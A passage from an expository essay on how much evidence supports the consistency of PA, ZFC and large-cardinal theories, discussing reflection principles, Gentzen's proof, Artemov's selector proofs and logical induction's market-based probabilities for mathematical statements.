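| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The calculation treats a theory's consistency as uncertain, but consistency is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory does not allow an ideal reasoner to be uncertain about mathematical facts. There are, however, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

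Waiting longer strengthens the evidence for consistency only if it raises d, the probability that a contradiction would have been found if the theory were inconsistent. Suppose that one in twenty of the inconsistent theories a person has in mind have no contradiction short enough for anyone to find. Then d cannot exceed 0.95. If the person starts out thinking consistency and inconsistency equally likely, the probability of inconsistency cannot fall below 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, even if Woodin's 10,000 years pass without a contradiction.

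### What determines the chance of discovery

A blind search for a contradiction will fail if even the shortest proof of one is too long to reach. A theory of the kind Rohit Parikh studied in 1971 shows how long such a proof can be. It adds a new word, "small", to PA, with three axioms: 0 is small, the number after a small number is small, and Graham's number is not small. The induction axioms of PA do not apply to the new word. The theory is inconsistent, because applying the second axiom repeatedly, starting from 0, eventually proves that Graham's number is small. There are shorter proofs of a contradiction, but even the shortest is far too long to write out.

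Searching through formal proofs would never refute this theory, but anyone who understands its axioms sees at once that it is inconsistent. For such a theory, d is close to 1 if people think about what the axioms mean and close to 0 if they only generate proofs. Mathematicians look for contradictions mainly by trying to understand a theory, so counting the proofs they have checked is not enough to estimate d.

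People have also tested ZFC less thoroughly than the amount of mathematics done in it suggests. As Feferman argued, most of mathematics needs only weak axioms. theHigherGeometer suggests that a contradiction in set theory or PA would hardly matter, because the important results can be proved in much weaker theories. If so, those results are poor tests of the stronger axioms. A contradiction that needs many uses of replacement would not show up in ordinary analysis or number theory.

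Deliberate attempts at refutation are better tests. Jack Silver, a leading set theorist, spent years trying to refute the existence of measurable cardinals. He did not succeed, but he and Kunen worked out the structure of the smallest inner models with a measurable cardinal in nearly as much detail as that of L. These models satisfy the generalized continuum hypothesis and have a definable well-ordering of the real numbers. If the theory were inconsistent, it would also prove the negation of each of these results, and a detailed analysis gives mathematicians many chances to notice such a contradiction.

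Set theorists have extended such analyses to Woodin cardinals but not to supercompact cardinals. A reasonable estimate of d is therefore highest for Woodin cardinals, lower for supercompact cardinals, and lowest for I0.

AI systems may also raise d, because they now write many formal proofs and search for errors in the software that checks them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in the number of bugs they found in Lean's checkers in 2026, but these were faults in programs, not contradictions in the theory behind Lean. How much this work raises d for ZFC depends on how much of it uses ZFC's strongest axioms.

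### How confidence passes to weaker theories

If T is at least as strong as S, a contradiction in S yields a contradiction in T, so S cannot be more likely to be inconsistent than T. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is inconsistent should put the chance at no more than 2% for ZFC and for PA. Likewise, someone who doubts that PA is consistent has at least as much reason to doubt that ZFC is.

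*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves, in a version of Lean's type theory with two universes, that ZF is consistent, assuming only that every statement is true or false. Surprisingly, the type theory does not need an axiom of choice for this proof. Anyone who trusts this type theory can conclude that the 215-state machine runs forever. A person who doubts ZF learns less, because a consistent theory that proves Con(ZF) must rely on assumptions that ZF cannot justify.

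If two theories are equiconsistent, any evidence that one is consistent is equally evidence for the other. The full axiom of determinacy is equiconsistent with the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, so researchers who derived its consequences in the 1960s and 1970s were also testing Woodin cardinals, years before anyone defined them. If either theory had a short contradiction, two groups with different methods could have found it. The effort that counts towards d therefore includes work on every theory of the same consistency strength, and on weaker theories to the extent that a contradiction might already occur in them.

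Refuting a strong theory gives little reason to doubt weaker ones unless the refutation relies on assumptions they share. Russell's paradox showed that Frege's system was inconsistent, but later logicians showed that his derivation of arithmetic needs only a principle that is consistent if and only if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is.

### Baker's objection to induction in mathematics

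The philosopher Alan Baker denies that checking individual cases supports a claim about all numbers. In *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), he discusses Goldbach's conjecture, which computers had checked for an enormous range of even numbers. These numbers are all tiny compared with almost all other numbers, and a number's size often affects its arithmetical properties, so Baker concludes that they are a biased sample.

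A well-known example of this bias involves the logarithmic integral, which approximates the number of primes up to x. Except for some very small values of x, it overestimates that number in every case that anyone has computed. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it also underestimates the number infinitely often, and later work shows that this first happens below about 10³¹⁷. The Laver tables are another example, if I3 is true.

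Baker also argues that mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture does not come from counting cases. Larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways, so a counterexample seems less likely as the numbers grow. No similar trend supports consistency. The number of possible proofs grows quickly with their length, and nothing about short proofs suggests that longer ones are less likely to end in a contradiction.

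One reply is that the same objection would apply to physics. Physicists have tested their laws only in a small region of space and time, but most people think these tests support the laws elsewhere. In *Arithmetic, Enumerative Induction and Size Bias* (2021), Alexander Paseau distinguishes several forms of scepticism about small numbers and raises difficulties for each. But physicists usually have no reason to expect their region to be special, whereas Littlewood's theorem and similar results give mathematicians a specific reason to distrust small cases.

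A better reply for consistency is that mathematicians do not sample proofs in order of length. A general theorem can cover infinitely many cases, and a definition can shorten a proof that would otherwise be too long to write. The contradictions in the table of refuted theories also came from ideas that fit on a page or two, not from long searches. This suggests that a flaw in a basic concept often has a short proof. However, the refuted theories are a biased sample too, since people are more likely to find short contradictions than long ones.

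Baker's objection is strongest against someone who trusts ZFC only because no one has yet derived a contradiction from it. It has less force against someone who relies on a detailed picture of what the axioms describe, because that picture, if it is right, rules out proofs of a contradiction of any length. But a sceptic about ZFC doubts the picture of sets forming in stages, and the record of failed refutations cannot show that it is right.

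## Whether accepting a theory commits one to its consistency

Most mathematicians accept the axioms of PA because they regard them as truths about the natural numbers, not because nobody has refuted them. Truths cannot contradict one another, so many philosophers conclude that anyone justified in accepting PA is thereby justified in accepting Con(PA), even though PA does not prove it. If they are right, reflecting on axioms one already accepts can justify new ones without new evidence.

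### Three reflection principles

In proof theory, a reflection principle for PA expresses the idea that whatever PA proves is true. There are three standard versions:

- *Local reflection* adds, for every arithmetical sentence A, the axiom "if PA proves A, then A".
- *Uniform reflection* adds, for every arithmetical formula A(x), the axiom "for every number n, if PA proves A(n), then A(n)".
- *Global reflection* adds a single axiom, "every arithmetical sentence that PA proves is true".

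Each version of reflection implies Con(PA). Local reflection includes the axiom "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, PA does not prove 0 = 1, so PA is consistent. Uniform reflection implies Con(PA) because it includes local reflection, and global reflection does so because "0 = 1" is not true. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that uniform reflection is strictly stronger than local reflection. Con(PA) alone gives reflection only for Π1 sentences. PA cannot supply the other reflection axioms itself, because by Löb's theorem it proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when it already proves A.

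The usual argument for global reflection is that the axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. This argument uses induction on the length of proofs, applied to a property defined with the word "true". PA's induction axioms cover only properties that arithmetic can express, and by Tarski's theorem arithmetical truth is not one of them. If we add to PA the usual rules for "true" and the statement that all PA's axioms are true, but do not extend induction to properties defined with "true", the enlarged theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. Extending induction to these properties gives global reflection, but is a new assumption.

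Philosophers also disagree about whether the argument can justify its conclusion. Zicchetti (2023) relates the question to a debate about perception. Liberals hold that seeing a table can justify believing that it is there, without any prior reason to trust one's eyes. If the same view is applied to PA, the argument can justify its conclusion. Conservatives hold that a prior reason is needed, and on their view the argument fails to justify its conclusion.

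### Adding reflection through the ordinals

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding consistency statements to a theory. Let PA₀ be PA, and let PAₙ₊₁ be PAₙ plus the axiom Con(PAₙ). Combining all of these theories gives PAω, which does not prove its own consistency either, so one can add Con(PAω) and continue through further ordinals. In the 1960s Solomon Feferman studied progressions that add reflection principles in the same way.

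The sentence Con(T) depends on how one describes the axioms of T, so each infinite stage needs a program that lists the earlier stages. Many programs describe the same ordinal, and the choice of program affects what the next stage proves.

Turing used this freedom to show that, for any true Π1 sentence, some progression proves it. Such a sentence claims that every number has a certain checkable property. A program can list PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, testing one more number before each step. If it finds a counterexample, it instead lists the stage just after the one it is defining. If the claim is true, this never happens, and the program describes PAω in an unusual way. If the claim is false, the program describes a theory that has its own consistency as an axiom, which makes the theory inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. PA can prove that if the claim is false, the described theory is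 inconsistent. Adding the consistency of that theory as an axiom therefore makes the claim provable.

Feferman's 1962 completeness theorem extends the result. If each stage adds uniform reflection, every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage, for some choice of programs.

Neither theorem gives a way to discover truths. In Turing's construction, the program describes a legitimate stage only if the claim is true, so one would already need to know the claim to trust the program. No machine could list enough trustworthy programs to cover every case. If it could, it could also list all the true arithmetical sentences and no false ones, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

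Cheng cites Turing's theorem as evidence of the unifying power of Con(PA), and suggests that iterating consistency statements along a natural system of notations can establish all true Π1 sentences. But if a machine can list the stages along a natural path, their combined theorems form a single formal theory, which leaves some true Π1 sentence undecided. After Turing, Feferman required that an earlier stage prove an ordering is a well-order before that ordering could be used to add further stages. For theories of sets of numbers built up in this way, the process stops at the ordinal Γ₀.

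### The implicit commitment thesis

According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is also committed to some statements the theory does not prove, such as its consistency or its reflection principles. Feferman described reflection as finding out what one ought to accept on the same grounds as the original theory.

In 2014 the philosopher Walter Dean objected that some coherent positions justify a theory and nothing stronger. He called such theories epistemically stable. One of his examples is William Tait's account of finitism, the view that mathematics should not assume completed infinite collections. Tait identified finitist mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory weaker than PA that deals with functions computed by simple recursions. The other is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly those arithmetical truths that people can recognize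 from their understanding of the natural numbers. If accepting a theory committed one to its consistency, each position would also justify something beyond the theory that is supposed to mark its limit.

The extra commitment can be large, as when uniform reflection is added to primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) formulated with quantifiers. For each number n, PRA proves that if 0 has a property and the property always passes from a number to its successor, then n has it. The proof applies the second assumption n times. PRA can also prove that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection then gives the conclusion for all n at once, which is the induction axiom for that property. A finitist who accepted uniform reflection would therefore have to accept all of Peano arithmetic (PA).

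*The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories*, by Nicolai and Piazza (2019), divides the commitment into two parts. The fixed part, which they call the semantic core, includes the claim that the theory's axioms are true. The variable part depends on why a person accepts the theory, and it may include reflection principles. This division makes the thesis compatible with Dean's examples but gives up the claim that everyone who accepts PA is committed to Con(PA).

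*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) defends a stronger version based on mathematical certainty, meaning having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose a person is certain of PA's axioms but doubts "if PA proves A, then A". The person must then find it plausible that PA proves A and A is false. But if the axioms hold, their consequences hold too, so the person would have a reason to doubt the axioms.

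Brauer adds the condition that people must be able to recognize the theory, under some description, as something they accept. According to Brauer, Tait's finitist does not meet this condition, so Dean's first example does not apply. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the fully general thesis and defends a slightly weaker one.

Brauer's argument relies on the idea that there is no plausible scenario in which PA's axioms are true and PA is inconsistent. Formally, nonstandard models in which Con(PA) is false are such scenarios, since PA's axioms hold in them. Brauer can correctly reply that the supposed proof of a contradiction in such a model is not finite. But PA's axioms do not rule these models out, so the reply relies on an understanding of "finite" that goes beyond the axioms.

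### Entitlement without evidence

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, agrees with Dean that nobody is irrational for accepting PA and nothing more. He defends a weaker claim, that people who know PA can come to know Con(PA) without justifying it. Cheng cites Horsten's paper to support a stronger claim that Horsten rejects, that accepting PA rationally commits one to Con(PA).

Horsten uses Crispin Wright's notion of epistemic entitlement, a warrant that does not require evidence. Some inquiries, such as using the senses to learn about the external world, rest on presuppositions. Wright holds that people are entitled to rely on such a presupposition if they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The consistency of PA is a presupposition of proving theorems in PA, and Horsten argues that it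 meets both conditions.

Wright held that an entitlement of this kind permits people to rely on a claim, but not to believe it. Horsten tries to get from reliance to belief by describing how a mathematician might reflect. The mathematician first notices that they accept induction for any arithmetical formula, and infers that they are disposed to believe everything PA proves. They then realize that their commitment to PA would collapse if they derived a contradiction from it. At that point they can either revise the commitment or come to believe that PA is consistent. Horsten makes this argument only for consistency, not for uniform or global reflection.

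Frege seems to have met Wright's two conditions before he received Russell's letter, yet his system was inconsistent. Entitlement therefore cannot distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one that nobody has yet refuted. Horsten's argument is about knowledge, and he assumes that PA is true and that the mathematician is justified in believing its axioms. Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, recalls Wright's own warning that discovering a commitment is different from demonstrating that it is true.

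Martin Fischer, Horsten and Carlo Nicolai extended the approach to theories with a truth predicate. According to Brocci and Leigh (2026), in *Minimising disquotational truth*, Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai proposed that a theory of truth deserves trust only if it is consistent with its own reflection principles. Two well-known theories in classical logic fail this test, so the three adopted a theory in a nonclassical logic. They had to add repeated reflection principles to it to obtain new arithmetical theorems. Brocci and Leigh object that reflection would produce the same theorems without any notion of truth. They propose a stronger theory of truth that proves new arithmetical theorems without added reflection principles.

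### From every instance to the general claim

Łełyk and Nicolai try to derive the commitment to reflection from two weaker conditions. The first is that if an efficient procedure, which a weak theory can verify, turns every proof in theory T into a proof of the same sentence in theory U, then accepting U involves every commitment that accepting T does. The second is that if a weak theory proves that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to "for every n, A(n)".

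For each pair of numbers p and n, PA proves the sentence "if p is a PA-proof of A(n), then A(n)". A machine can check whether p is a PA-proof of A(n). If it is, PA proves A(n), and if it is not, PA proves that it is not. Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore gives no new theorems, so by the first condition it creates no new commitments. By the second condition, the commitments include uniform reflection, the general statement that for all p and n, if p is a PA-proof of A(n), then A(n).

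Anyone who accepts PA but not uniform reflection must therefore reject one of the conditions. The second is easier to doubt. A person may accept induction for every formula by grasping a single general pattern, but the sentences in this argument are acceptable only because PA proves them, so accepting all of them at once already depends on trusting PA's proofs in general.

Cezary Cieśliński's theory of believability takes a similar step. It adds to PA a predicate meaning "believable", which applies to all of PA's theorems. Under one of its rules, if every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is believable, then so is the general claim. *Reflecting on believability* argues that the theory does better than its main rivals, but also finds that it does not support the idea that truth is an epistemically light notion, which was one of the theory's aims.

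Gheorghiu reaches Con(PA) through a theory of meaning based on rules of inference. In this theory, PA "supports" a general claim if it supports every instance that has a name in the language of arithmetic. PA then supports Con(PA) without proving it. If one adds infinitely many unused names to the language, PA supports only what it proves, so it no longer supports Con(PA). The result therefore depends on treating the named numbers as all the numbers there are.

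### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that PA is consistent. It uses the ordinals below ε₀, which is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on. In the form usually taught, the proof assigns one of these ordinals to every derivation in PA and gives a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another such derivation with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

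Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, so the proof does not need infinite sets. A small example suggests why a descending sequence of these ordinals must end. A sequence starting at ω + 5 can take at most five steps down to ω. The next step must be to a finite number, which leaves only finitely many more steps. Sequences starting at larger ordinals can be much longer, but they still end.

PRA can prove every part of the argument except the claim that there is no infinite descent. PRA plus this claim neither contains PA nor is contained in it. Gentzen thus made a specific assumption about one ordering instead of assuming that PA's induction axioms are consistent. This is more informative than the short proof in ZFC, which relies simply on the fact that the natural numbers satisfy PA.

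Whether Gentzen's proof gives someone a better reason to trust PA depends on why they believe its assumption that there is no infinite descent below ε₀. The usual argument rules out infinite descent below ω, then below ω^ω, and so on, using induction for more complex properties at each level. PA can prove this result for each ordinal below ε₀, as Gadsby (2025) recounts in *Properties of Selector Proofs*. It can also prove that it has all these proofs, but it cannot prove the general statement that covers them. Someone who accepts the assumption for this reason is therefore using PA's form of reasoning and then generalizing from all the instances. This will be no more convincing than PA to anyone who doubts induction for complex properties. However, someone who understands the ordering directly has a reason, independent of PA, to believe that PA is consistent.

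### Artemov's selector proofs

In *Provability of Consistency*, a survey of recent work, Sergei Artemov (2026) restates his argument that PA can prove its own consistency if consistency is a scheme of instances instead of one sentence. The scheme contains the sentences "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not code a proof of a contradiction" and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences. Artemov asks whether PA can prove the whole scheme uniformly.

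A selector proof of a scheme consists of a program, called the selector, that takes any number n and produces a proof of the nth instance, and an ordinary proof that the selector always succeeds. Artemov explains in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) why the program must be explicit. If PA proved only that every instance has some proof, we would need to trust PA further to conclude that the instances really are provable. But when PA proves that a particular computation yields a proof of an instance, PA can also prove the instance.

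Artemov's example is PAω, the theory that combines all the finite stages of Turing's progression. Let D be any derivation in PAω. It uses only finitely many axioms, so it is a derivation in some PAₙ, and a program can find a suitable n. Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PAω, and PAω uses it to prove that D does not end in a contradiction. The same program works for every D, and PAω can verify this. By Gödel's second theorem, PAω still does not prove the single sentence Con(PAω).

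For PA, the selector uses partial definitions of truth. No arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each k there is one that defines it for formulas of complexity at most k. Given a derivation, the selector computes a k large enough to cover every line. It then constructs a PA-proof that each line is true under the definition for that k and that 0 = 1 is not, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

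*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner 2026) extends the method to ZF and many other theories that can prove the consistency of each finite collection of their own axioms. For each derivation, the selector picks out the axioms used in it and gives a proof that they are consistent.

### What is left of Gödel's theorem

Artemov accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but he argues that Con(PA) means more than that PA is consistent. His reason is that in nonstandard models "every number" also covers extra elements that do not code any real derivation. But the same is true of every general statement in PA, including the commutative law of addition. If "every number" has its ordinary meaning, Con(PA) means exactly that no derivation in PA ends in a contradiction.

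The work on selector proofs does clarify the scope of Gödel's theorem. Gadsby showed that if a selector uses only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, PA also proves the general claim. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out any such selector for PA's consistency. Artemov's selector avoids this problem because more complex derivations require more of PA's induction axioms.

Critics object that selector proofs of consistency are too easy to find. Another selector checks whether n codes a proof of a contradiction. If n doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a formal proof of the required instance. If n does, the selector derives the instance from the contradiction. In a 2019 mailing-list discussion, the philosopher Riki Heck pointed out that a fragment of PA can show that PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 proves every instance of its own consistency scheme. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov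 Consistency"*, replied that this was not the proposed notion of consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's actual proof was just an informal version of the same weak result. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to the same list, recalled that Michael Detlefsen had argued for a similar conclusion long before.

Artemov now requires a selector to come from a genuine mathematical proof of consistency, which excludes the trivial selector. Whether a proof is genuine depends on informal judgment, but so does the usual interpretation of Gödel's theorem. Rosser devised an artificial definition of provability that ignores a proof of a statement if a proof of its negation comes earlier. PA can prove its own consistency under this definition, but logicians dismiss the result because the definition does not express ordinary provability. Artemov's requirement is therefore reasonable, but the formal selector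 proof cannot show that a theory meets it.

Gadsby describes exactly what the formal part shows. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W if and only if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is PA, this condition is the trivial "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA with Con(PA), because that theory would then prove its own consistency. The method is still useful for comparing theories. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used it to show that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds certain weakened reflection principles.

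Likewise, for every Π1 sentence, PA has a selector proof of all the instances if and only if PA with Con(PA) proves the sentence itself. Anyone who infers such sentences from selector proofs of their instances is in effect adopting Con(PA) as an axiom. Without that inference, selector proofs give only instances that PA already proves.

### Would it convince someone who doubts PA?

Someone who suspects that PA is inconsistent worries about derivations that nobody has examined yet. Once a derivation is written out, anyone can check whether it ends in a contradiction by reading its last line. The selector gives a much longer argument for the same conclusion, and that argument uses induction for formulas at least as complex as those in the derivation. Edward Nelson doubted exactly these uses of induction, so he would have had no reason to accept the argument.

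Artemov says that a selector proof replaces trust in infinitely many derivations with a check of one finite certificate. Grobner similarly describes selector proofs as more than separate verifications of each instance, though weaker than Con(PA). But if PA were inconsistent, it would also prove that the selector always succeeds, so checking the certificate cannot reveal whether PA is consistent. The case for consistency therefore depends on the informal proof that accompanies the certificate. Each step of that proof is available in PA, so although someone who already trusts PA may find it illuminating, it gives a doubter no independent evidence.

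Artemov also claims that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves. A program could use a selector to certify that any particular derivation does not end in a contradiction, but it could check this more simply by reading the derivation's last line. To rely on all its future proofs without checking them, it would need a reflection principle. Selector proofs do not supply one because, as Artemov stresses, they add no new theorems to PA.

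Artemov also uses selector proofs against an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. They argued that human minds surpass any machine because people can see that a consistent machine's theory is consistent, while the machine cannot prove it. Their argument has a problem even without selector proofs, because Gödel's theorem does not establish whether the machine's theory is consistent, so people need some other reason to believe that it is.

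## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements

The earlier calculation about undiscovered contradictions assumed an initial probability, such as 1/2, that a theory is consistent. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such a probability for mathematical claims that a proof could settle.

### Why calculation could teach nothing

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the basic facts of arithmetic, so it must be as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, and if it is false, its probability must be 0. An ideal reasoner would therefore know whether the digit is a 7 before calculating it.

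The same holds for the statement that ZFC has no contradiction of at most a million symbols. A finite search would settle it, so its probability is 0 or 1 from the start, and a century of failed attempts to refute it could not raise that probability. I. J. Good pointed out the general problem in 1950. Ian Hacking later suggested applying the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. But this leaves open what probabilities to assign before the proof, when mathematicians need them.

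### Gaifman's conditions

In 1964 Haim Gaifman studied probabilities for the sentences of a formal language. Relative to a base theory such as PA, an assignment P is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- If the theory proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If the theory refutes A, then P(A) = 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

No algorithm can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities for PA. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove this by turning the probabilities into a complete theory. For each sentence of arithmetic in turn, they adopt either the sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything adopted so far above 0. At least one choice always works, and an algorithm that could compute the probabilities to any accuracy would eventually find one that does. It could then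 decide every sentence of arithmetic consistently with PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

An algorithm can still produce a sequence of guesses that converges to a coherent assignment. Mercier and colleagues think this is of little use, because no one can tell at any stage how far the current guess is from the limit.

Gaifman also considered a stronger condition, under which the probability of "for every n, A(n)" is the limit of the probabilities of "A(0)", "A(0) and A(1)", and so on. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends the condition to a richer logic. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that the probabilities constructed in that paper have no computable approximation.

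Mercier and colleagues show that the only coherent assignment for arithmetic that meets the stronger condition gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. PA settles the checkable facts about particular numbers, and the condition then fixes the probabilities of general claims about those facts, then of increasingly complex claims. No arithmetical formula can define this assignment, by Tarski's theorem. Con(PA) would have probability 1 under it, because PA proves every instance of Con(PA).

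Mercier and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a computable probability function that learns logically, and they suggest looking for weaker requirements. Logical induction uses a weaker requirement, that probabilities be coherent only in the limit.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.70 means anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents.

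Each day n has a finite list of sentences proved so far, and the list only grows. For example, it might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Traders are programs that place orders after seeing the current and past prices. A trader's computing time on day n must be at most some fixed polynomial in n, and the size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices.

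Most sentences are still undecided on any given day, so the definition uses the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels everything on the current list true. A trader exploits the market if, across all plausible worlds and days, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no permitted trader exploits it.

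A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the base theory is ZFC, and the prices of CH and its negation are 0.30 and 0.50. A trader who buys one share of each pays 80 cents for a pair worth $1 in every plausible world. If the gap lasted, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so the sum of the two prices must approach 1.

### A trader who profits from a recurring truth

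Let φₙ be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 10ⁿ symbols". If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by a finite check, but φₙ may not appear on the list until long after day n. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is always 0.80. A trader buys one share in that day's sentence, waits until the sentence appears on the list, and then buys a share in the sentence for the current day.

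| Moment | Total spent | Shares proved | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first purchase | $0.80 | 0 | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
| After the first proof | $0.80 | 1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| After the second purchase | $1.60 | 1 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| After the second proof | $1.60 | 2 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| After the tenth proof | $8.00 | 10 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

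The trader is never more than 80 cents down, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. More generally, a trader who buys only below 0.90 makes more than 10 cents on each share and never risks more than 90 cents. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep these prices below 0.90.

The actual trader needs two adjustments. "Buy below 0.90" is a discontinuous rule, so the trader instead buys a full share when the price is below 0.89, nothing when it is above 0.90, and a fraction in between. Checking whether the list already settles an old sentence may also take too long, so the trader treats the sentence as undecided until a time-limited check succeeds. With these changes, the price can fall below 0.89 on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1.

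This works for any sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly, however hard they are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. After proving enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy had reason to believe new ones before he could prove them.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also construct a logical inductor for any such list of theorems. Their algorithm combines the traders into a single fund, then chooses prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing.

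A program can list all the permitted traders, and on day n the fund includes the first n. For each trader, the algorithm makes copies with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past the limit in some plausible world. The copy of trader k with limit b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the fund. The weighted limits add up to $2, so losing copies can never cancel more than $2 of another copy's gains. If any trader could exploit the prices, the fund could too.

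The prices and the fund's orders depend on each other. Suppose we adjust any trial prices by raising each by the number of shares the fund would buy, or lowering it by the number the fund would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if the fund would buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the fixed price is 0.6. At a fixed point the fund does not trade, except perhaps to buy shares for $1 or sell them for nothing, and neither trade can make a profit.

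The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the fund gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The fund's total gain therefore never exceeds $1, so neither the fund nor any trader exploits the prices.

Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices because some sentences are about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. If traders could buy whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. Continuous orders ensure that a balancing price exists, and for a sequence of such sentences these prices tend to 0.50. Continuity also helps logical inductors rely on their own later prices in a limited sense.

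### Confidence that a theory is consistent

The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices satisfy Gaifman's three conditions. For any consistent theory T whose axioms a machine can list, and any computable function f, the price on day n of "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1 as n grows.

The function f can grow arbitrarily fast, because the sentence only has to include a program for f, not the value of f(n). T can also be much stronger than the base theory. If the base theory is PA, T could be ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals, if that theory is consistent. As with the trader above, PA proves each of these statements by a finite search, even if it cannot prove that T is consistent.

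Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this result is unimpressive by itself, since a program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone refuted it would do as well. But logical inductors also recognize inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write out an infinite sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the contradictions are extremely long.

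One example is a theory of the kind Parikh described, which says that Graham's number is not "small". The theory is inconsistent, but its contradictions are too long to write out. Graham's number is the 64th term of an infinite sequence, and each term gives a similar theory. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent tends to 1. Mathematicians similarly recognize a general flaw without finding a formal contradiction in each case.

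### Why the price of Con(PA) does not tend to 1

Con(PA) is independent of PA, and a logical inductor over PA gives every independent sentence a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of Con(PA) fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares when the price fell below 0.50, 25 cents when it fell below 0.25, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share, so the trader would get an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. PA never refutes Con(PA), so on every day there is a plausible world in which all the shares pay. The trader would therefore exploit the market. Buying shares in the negation of Con(PA) in the same way shows that the price of Con(PA) cannot tend to 1.

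This may seem to conflict with the result about finite searches. If the limiting price of Con(PA) is 0.7, then the limiting price of "PA has a contradiction of some length" is 0.3, even though the limiting price of "PA has a contradiction of at most m symbols" is 0 for every number m.

These prices are coherent because PA cannot rule out nonstandard models in which Con(PA) is false. The remaining 0.3 goes to completions of PA that are true only in such models. Under Gaifman's stronger condition, this 0.3 would go to Con(PA) instead, but no computable sequence of prices can converge to an assignment that meets that condition.

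The trading rules lead to the same result. A trader who buys shares in the finite statements makes a guaranteed profit each time a proof appears, but for a trader who buys Con(PA) at 0.70, there is always some plausible world in which the share is not worth $1.

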